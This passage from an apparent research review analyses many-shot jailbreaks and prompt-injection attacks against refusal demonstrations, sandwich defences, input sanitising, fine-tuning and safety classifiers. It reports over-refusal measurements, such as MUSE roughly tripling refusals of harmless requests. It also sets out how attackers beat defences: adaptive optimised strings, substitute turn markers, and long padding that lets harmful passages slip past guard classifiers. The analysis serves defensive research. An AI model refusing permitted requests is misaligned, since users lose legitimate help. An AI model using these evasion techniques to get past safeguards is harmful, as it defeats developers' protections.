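The direction of the difference depends on the model rather than the instruction. With both prompts, refusals gave higher safe rates than harmless exchanges on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-7B-Chat (both 2023), and lower rates on Pangu-Embedded-7B and both modes of Qwen3-8B (2025). One possible reason for the lower rates is that the examples show refusals of plainly worded requests, while the target request is disguised. This contrast might lead a model to treat the disguised request as a different case. The model would still be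 learning from the examples, but it would be learning something more specific than a general readiness to refuse. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

With the number of examples held fixed, harmful content clearly makes compliance more likely, while refusals have no consistent effect compared with harmless exchanges. The evidence that content matters is therefore stronger for jailbreaks than for safe demonstrations. These results don't rule out a shared mechanism, whether that means a learning process, a representation or a set of components.

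### Controls for a fair test

No published study appears to have separated *P* from *C* for both kinds of demonstration. Kim and colleagues matched the length of their contexts but included no refusals, and Wang and colleagues included refusals but didn't report matching their length or test many-shot jailbreaks. A fair test would need at least four controls:

- Equal length: refusals, compliant answers and harmless exchanges should match in both the number of tokens and the number of exchanges. Refusals are often short, so equal numbers of demonstrations can differ greatly in length.
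- Neutral text: prose of the same length, with no questions or answers, would show what length does alone. The difference between this prose and harmless exchanges would then give the effect of the format.
- Shuffled replies: in a prompt where the assistant answers harmless requests and refuses harmful ones, researchers could reassign the same replies to the requests at random. If refusal of the target request stayed just as likely, the model would be responding to how often the assistant refuses. If it became less likely, the model would also be using which requests the assistant refuses.
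- Swapped order: safe demonstrations should come before harmful ones in half the prompts and after them in the other half, with the target request always last, unlike in the earlier position test.

The opening instruction should be neutral, and researchers should check that the model can still do harmless tasks in the same contexts. The judge should read only the final request and reply, because a judge that reads the whole prompt could miss successful attacks in the longest contexts. Llama Guard 3 was the main judge in the tests by Chen and colleagues, and in *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu found that its detection of harmful passages fell from 66.1% to 14.5% as neutral text accumulated.

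## What this means for defences placed in the prompt

A developer who uses examples of refusal to protect a model has to decide how many to include, where to put them, and whether to also train the model to resist harmful demonstrations. The best choice depends on how the refusal examples and the harmful demonstrations interact.

### A fixed number of refusals

If safe demonstrations subtract a constant from the log-odds of compliance while each new harmful demonstration adds to them, a fixed number of refusals delays the crossover point but doesn't prevent it. On Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal that Chen and colleagues put after the request lowered the log-odds by about 3.7. If the starting log-odds are −4 and the evidence grows with the square root of the number of demonstrations, a refusal of that strength would move the crossover point in Bigelow and colleagues' formula from 16 harmful demonstrations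 to about 59, and modern context windows have room for many more.

The crossover point is also a lenient standard, because at that point the model complies half the time. With the same numbers, the defended model would comply with 5% of harmful requests at about 23 harmful demonstrations. Limiting the length of users' messages could make the delay long enough to be useful, but the developer would have to base the limit on the figure of 23. The limit would also stop users from submitting long documents.

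The developer could instead add more refusals. Chen and colleagues found that inserting ten safe examples added about 0.3 seconds per request on Llama-3.1-8B. At that rate, matching 256 harmful demonstrations one for one would add almost 8 seconds. A provider could avoid most of this delay by storing and reusing the computation for a fixed opening, but long attacks easily override refusals placed there. The model must process anything after the user's message afresh for each request, but one refusal there added only about 0.05 seconds.

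If models respond to the proportion of refusals in the prompt, instead of each refusal weakening the attack by a constant amount, a fixed number of refusals gives even less protection against a long attack.

### Control of the text nearest the reply

If position matters most, the developer's main concern should be who controls the last text before the reply. In an ordinary chat application, the developer's software can add a refusal after the user's message, and the user can't remove it. Anyone who downloads a model's weights controls the whole prompt and can leave the refusal out. When a model works as an agent, the last text may be a web page or a tool's output, which a third party could have written.

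Research on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads for a task, also suggests that late text keeps its influence. *MINE* (2026) compares several defences on Llama-3.1-70B against attackers who adapt to them. One is the "sandwich" defence, which repeats the user's task after the untrusted text. The table gives the attack success rates and adds the change in log-odds from each defence:

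| Defence | Shorter contexts | Change | Long contexts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | | 98.9% | |
| Reminder | 61.1% | −1.8 | 98.3% | −0.4 |
| Sandwich | 16.3% | −3.9 | 39.8% | −4.9 |

The attack beat the sandwich defence more often in long contexts, but the undefended attack was also stronger there. The sandwich lowered the log-odds of a successful attack by at least as much in long contexts as in short ones, while the reminder lost most of its effect. The two defences differ in content as well as position, so position may not be the only reason for this difference. The log-odds are also imprecise when success rates are close to 100%.

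Developers also train models to consider who wrote a piece of text, which could matter more than where it appears. In most chat models, a system message from the developer has more authority than a user's message. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 99.99% robustness in tests where a user tries to override higher-priority instructions. If a model discounted a user's demonstrations as it does a user's conflicting instructions, harmful demonstrations from the user would have little effect wherever they appeared. But a demonstration isn't an instruction, so training on conflicting instructions may not protect against it.

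### Costs for ordinary users

A defence that makes a model refuse more often may also make it refuse harmless requests. Chen and colleagues measured this over-refusal on XSTest, whose harmless requests superficially resemble harmful ones, and OKTest, which contains everyday questions. They compared their single refusal with MUSE, a method that fine-tunes the model for safety in long conversations:

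| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | Llama-3.1-8B, OKTest | Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest | Qwen2.5-7B, OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 8.0% | 19.3% | 1.6% |
| One refusal after the request | 9.2% | 8.4% | 19.7% | 3.2% |
| MUSE | 28.0% | 17.0% | 25.6% | 11.6% |

The increases from the single refusal are small, although Qwen's rate on OKTest doubled.

If the refusal had lowered the log-odds of compliance by 3.7 for every request, Llama's refusal rate on XSTest would have risen from 9% to about 80%, assuming the requests had similar starting odds. The refusal must therefore act mainly on harmful requests, or mainly when harmful demonstrations are present. The two-source theory predicts the first, because both the harmful and the safe source would answer a harmless question.

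The single refusal also had little effect on general ability. Llama's average score on seven benchmarks fell from 33.9 to 33.6. The average was 33.2 with ten safe examples, 32.1 with MUSE and 31.3 with another fine-tuning method. It combines tests with different scales, but no score fell by more than 0.5 points with the single refusal.

Wei and colleagues reported in 2023 that putting two refusals at the start of the prompt also did little harm to general performance. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, Vicuna's score fell from 70.3 to 69.8 and GPT-4's rose from 88.1 to 89.4. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of ten, Vicuna's score fell from 6.68 to 6.59 and GPT-4's rose from 8.89 to 9.24. The refusals added no more than 2% to the running time.

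GLUE and MT-Bench aren't designed to detect over-refusal, and Chen and colleagues gave over-refusal rates only for their own defence and MUSE. These studies therefore don't show how many harmless requests a model would wrongly refuse if a developer put example refusals at the start of the prompt, as the in-context defence usually does.

### Attackers who optimise against the defence

A fixed defence may work well against existing attacks but fail once attackers know about it. Wei and colleagues tested this in 2023 with attackers who had full access to the model and could see the safe demonstrations while optimising their attacks. The main attack added an automatically generated string to the request. Two demonstrations of refusal lowered its average success rate across three models from 65% to 40%. They lowered the success rate of a second attack, which optimised text placed before the request,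 from 67% to 44%.

The table compares the first attack with a version whose string the attackers had generated on other models, without taking the defence into account. The log-odds are calculated from the success rates:

| Model | String made for other models | Change | String optimised against the defence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60% → 4% | −3.6 | 95% → 75% | −1.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 21% → 0% | | 38% → 20% | −0.9 |
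| Qwen-7B | 35% → 21% | −0.7 | 63% → 24% | −1.7 |

When the attackers adapted, the refusals had about half as much effect on the log-odds on Vicuna but more effect on Qwen, so the results don't show that attackers can always cancel the refusals by optimising against them. Still, adaptive attacks succeeded more often than non-adaptive ones against all three defended models, and developers should plan for those higher success rates.

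Wei and colleagues found that example refusals worked better against the adaptive attack than a written safety reminder. The reminder, which they put only in the system message, lowered the attack's average success rate to 55%. In the many-shot tests by Anil and colleagues, a written warning worked better than example refusals.

These attackers didn't use harmful demonstrations, and all the models date from 2023. Chen and colleagues don't report a similar test of their final refusal, and they call for future work to use more adaptive adversaries. Their refusal is the same for every user and its wording is published, so the low success rates of existing attacks against it may not hold for new ones.

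### Training that flattens the slope

Training could protect against long attacks better than a fixed number of refusals in the prompt if it kept the effect of harmful demonstrations from growing as more were added. It would be practical only if the model could still learn ordinary tasks from context. In April 2025, Ackerman and Panickssery tested this on the 2024 model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by comparing fine-tuning, input sanitising and the two combined.

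Input sanitising strips user messages of the special markers that separate a user's words from the assistant's, so fabricated exchanges look less like a real conversation. Ackerman and Panickssery assumed that attackers would respond by marking the turns in another way, and included such attacks in both training and testing.

The table shows how often two judge models approved of the replies to the longest attacks, which had 28 demonstrations for the third set of questions and 48 for the others. The slopes of the loss curves are in brackets. A negative slope means that more demonstrations still made the harmful reply more likely:

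| Test set | No defence | Sanitising | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, source used in training | 55% | 99% (−0.022) | 98% (−0.011) | 98% (−0.013) |
| Harmful questions, second source | 71% | 100% (−0.003) | 99% (+0.010) | 100% (+0.003) |
| Harmful questions, third source | 79% | 100% (−0.007) | 96% (+0.002) | 100% (+0.001) |
| Insults | 4% | 37% (−0.013) | 99% (+0.001) | 99% (+0.005) |

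Sanitising alone almost eliminated harmful answers in the three question sets, but the slope stayed negative in every test. Sanitising is therefore less secure than the low rate of harmful answers suggests, since longer attacks could still succeed. Fine-tuning removed the negative slope in three of the four tests, including both question sets from sources not used in training. Combining the two methods usually gave the highest loss on harmful replies at the longest attack length, although the slope for the first question set remained negative.

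Anil and colleagues had found that both sanitising and fine-tuning raised the intercept without changing the slope. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that sanitising worked better in their tests partly because Llama-3.1-8B is a weak model and couldn't interpret the substitute markers. If so, sanitising would give a more capable model less protection. They expect fine-tuning to have a clearer advantage over sanitising in larger models, but they didn't test any.

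The range of attack lengths is a more serious limitation. Ackerman and Panickssery projected that jailbreaks would work again at about 256 shots, which would need about 32,000 tokens, four times the 8,192-token window they gave for the model. But an attack of that length would fit in the Llama 3.1 models that Kim and colleagues tested, with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. It is not yet known whether the flatter slope continues that far.

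Fine-tuning did little harm to the model's other abilities. Its average MT-Bench score fell from 7.85 to 7.73, which wasn't statistically significant. On a test with 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones that looked harmful, the fine-tuned model refused fewer of the harmless requests and still refused the harmful ones. MUSE had roughly tripled Llama's over-refusal on XSTest, so the side effects of training depend on how developers do it.

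The clearest drawback was in style. After long harmless conversations, one judge preferred the original model's reply 52% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 23%. For the other judge, the figures were 59% and 20%. The fine-tuned model used fewer lists and explained less. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that more varied training conversations would reduce this effect.

These results and the digit-labelling task, on which fine-tuning made no difference, suggest that training can weaken learning from harmful demonstrations without much damage to ordinary in-context learning. However, Ackerman and Panickssery had less success with steering vectors, some of which they designed to help the model distinguish a user's text from its own. At every layer and strength they tried, the vectors either failed to stop the jailbreak or also disturbed normal in-context processing. Perhaps the two kinds of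 learning share machinery, and fine-tuning can teach a model to use it selectively but a fixed vector can't. Or the vectors may have been a poor choice.

Another version of the training also had the model learn to predict the harmful replies inside the fabricated conversations. This flattened the slopes very effectively, but Ackerman and Panickssery abandoned it because the model might have been learning to behave badly.

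If safe and harmful demonstrations share a mechanism, training against one could also weaken the other. A model that learns to ignore how the assistant behaved in earlier exchanges might ignore refusals as well as compliant answers. Something like this happened to the models Anil and colleagues fine-tuned, which stopped benefiting from further benign examples. If the two effects are separate, a developer could train the model against harmful demonstrations and still use safe ones in the prompt.

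Ackerman and Panickssery's results don't settle this. After a long series of refusals, the judges approved of nearly all the replies to harmful requests from both the original and the fine-tuned model. But the fine-tuned model responded appropriately at least 96% of the time without any examples, so the refusals could barely improve on that. A better test would add safe demonstrations to the prompt during an attack that still sometimes succeeds against a fine-tuned model.

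### What developers report in 2026

In reports from 2026, developers describe several layers of protection that rely heavily on training and separate classifiers. OpenAI combines trained refusals with classifiers and later detection of misuse. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's activations to detect cyber abuse. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, it put more effort into training the model itself. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

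OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as more robust to jailbreaks, "including across longer trajectories". This claim is relevant to many-shot jailbreaks. The jailbreak section of the system card reports one test on a fixed set of adversarial prompts and another with attackers that adapt over several turns, but no test that varies the number of harmful demonstrations. OpenAI ran both tests without its production classifiers and used some attackers that it had kept out of training.

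We can't tell from a higher refusal rate alone whether training changed the intercept (the starting probability of compliance) or the slope (how quickly compliance becomes more likely as harmful demonstrations are added). The improvement in the cyber tests is about 2.0 in log-odds. If that came entirely from a lower intercept, more harmful demonstrations would still make compliance more likely, and a long enough attack might succeed. Plotting refusals against the number of harmful demonstrations would help distinguish the two.

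OpenAI's multi-turn test also gives attackers a set number of attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids giving harmful help in all of them. Defences in the prompt can look much weaker by this standard. If an attack succeeds 4.2% of the time, as it did against the final refusal on Llama, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is about 58%.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why developers use several layers of safeguards. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested whether the model would help people evade biological screening. An early version with the classifiers switched off rarely refused, while versions with all the production safeguards always refused, so the full system could look secure even when the model's own refusals were weak. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every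 request on this test.

Anthropic also uses classifiers, which it describes as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse. It introduced a new set with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In tests of Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn conversations. This is recent evidence that text in the prompt still helps a trained model, but the text consisted of instructions, so it doesn't show that examples of refusal would help as much.

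Protection also varies by type of misuse. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, said that testers took about five hours to jailbreak one model for a narrow category of biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms. The speaker attributed the difference to companies' focus on a few kinds of misuse. A developer mainly concerned with other harms may therefore rely more on defences in the prompt than the headline results suggest.

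A classifier that receives only the reply would miss the harmful demonstrations in the prompt. One that receives the whole conversation may still miss them if the conversation is long, since the guardrails in *LongGuard* detected far fewer harmful passages as the amount of neutral text around them grew. Developers who rely on such classifiers therefore also need to test them at the longest context their service allows.
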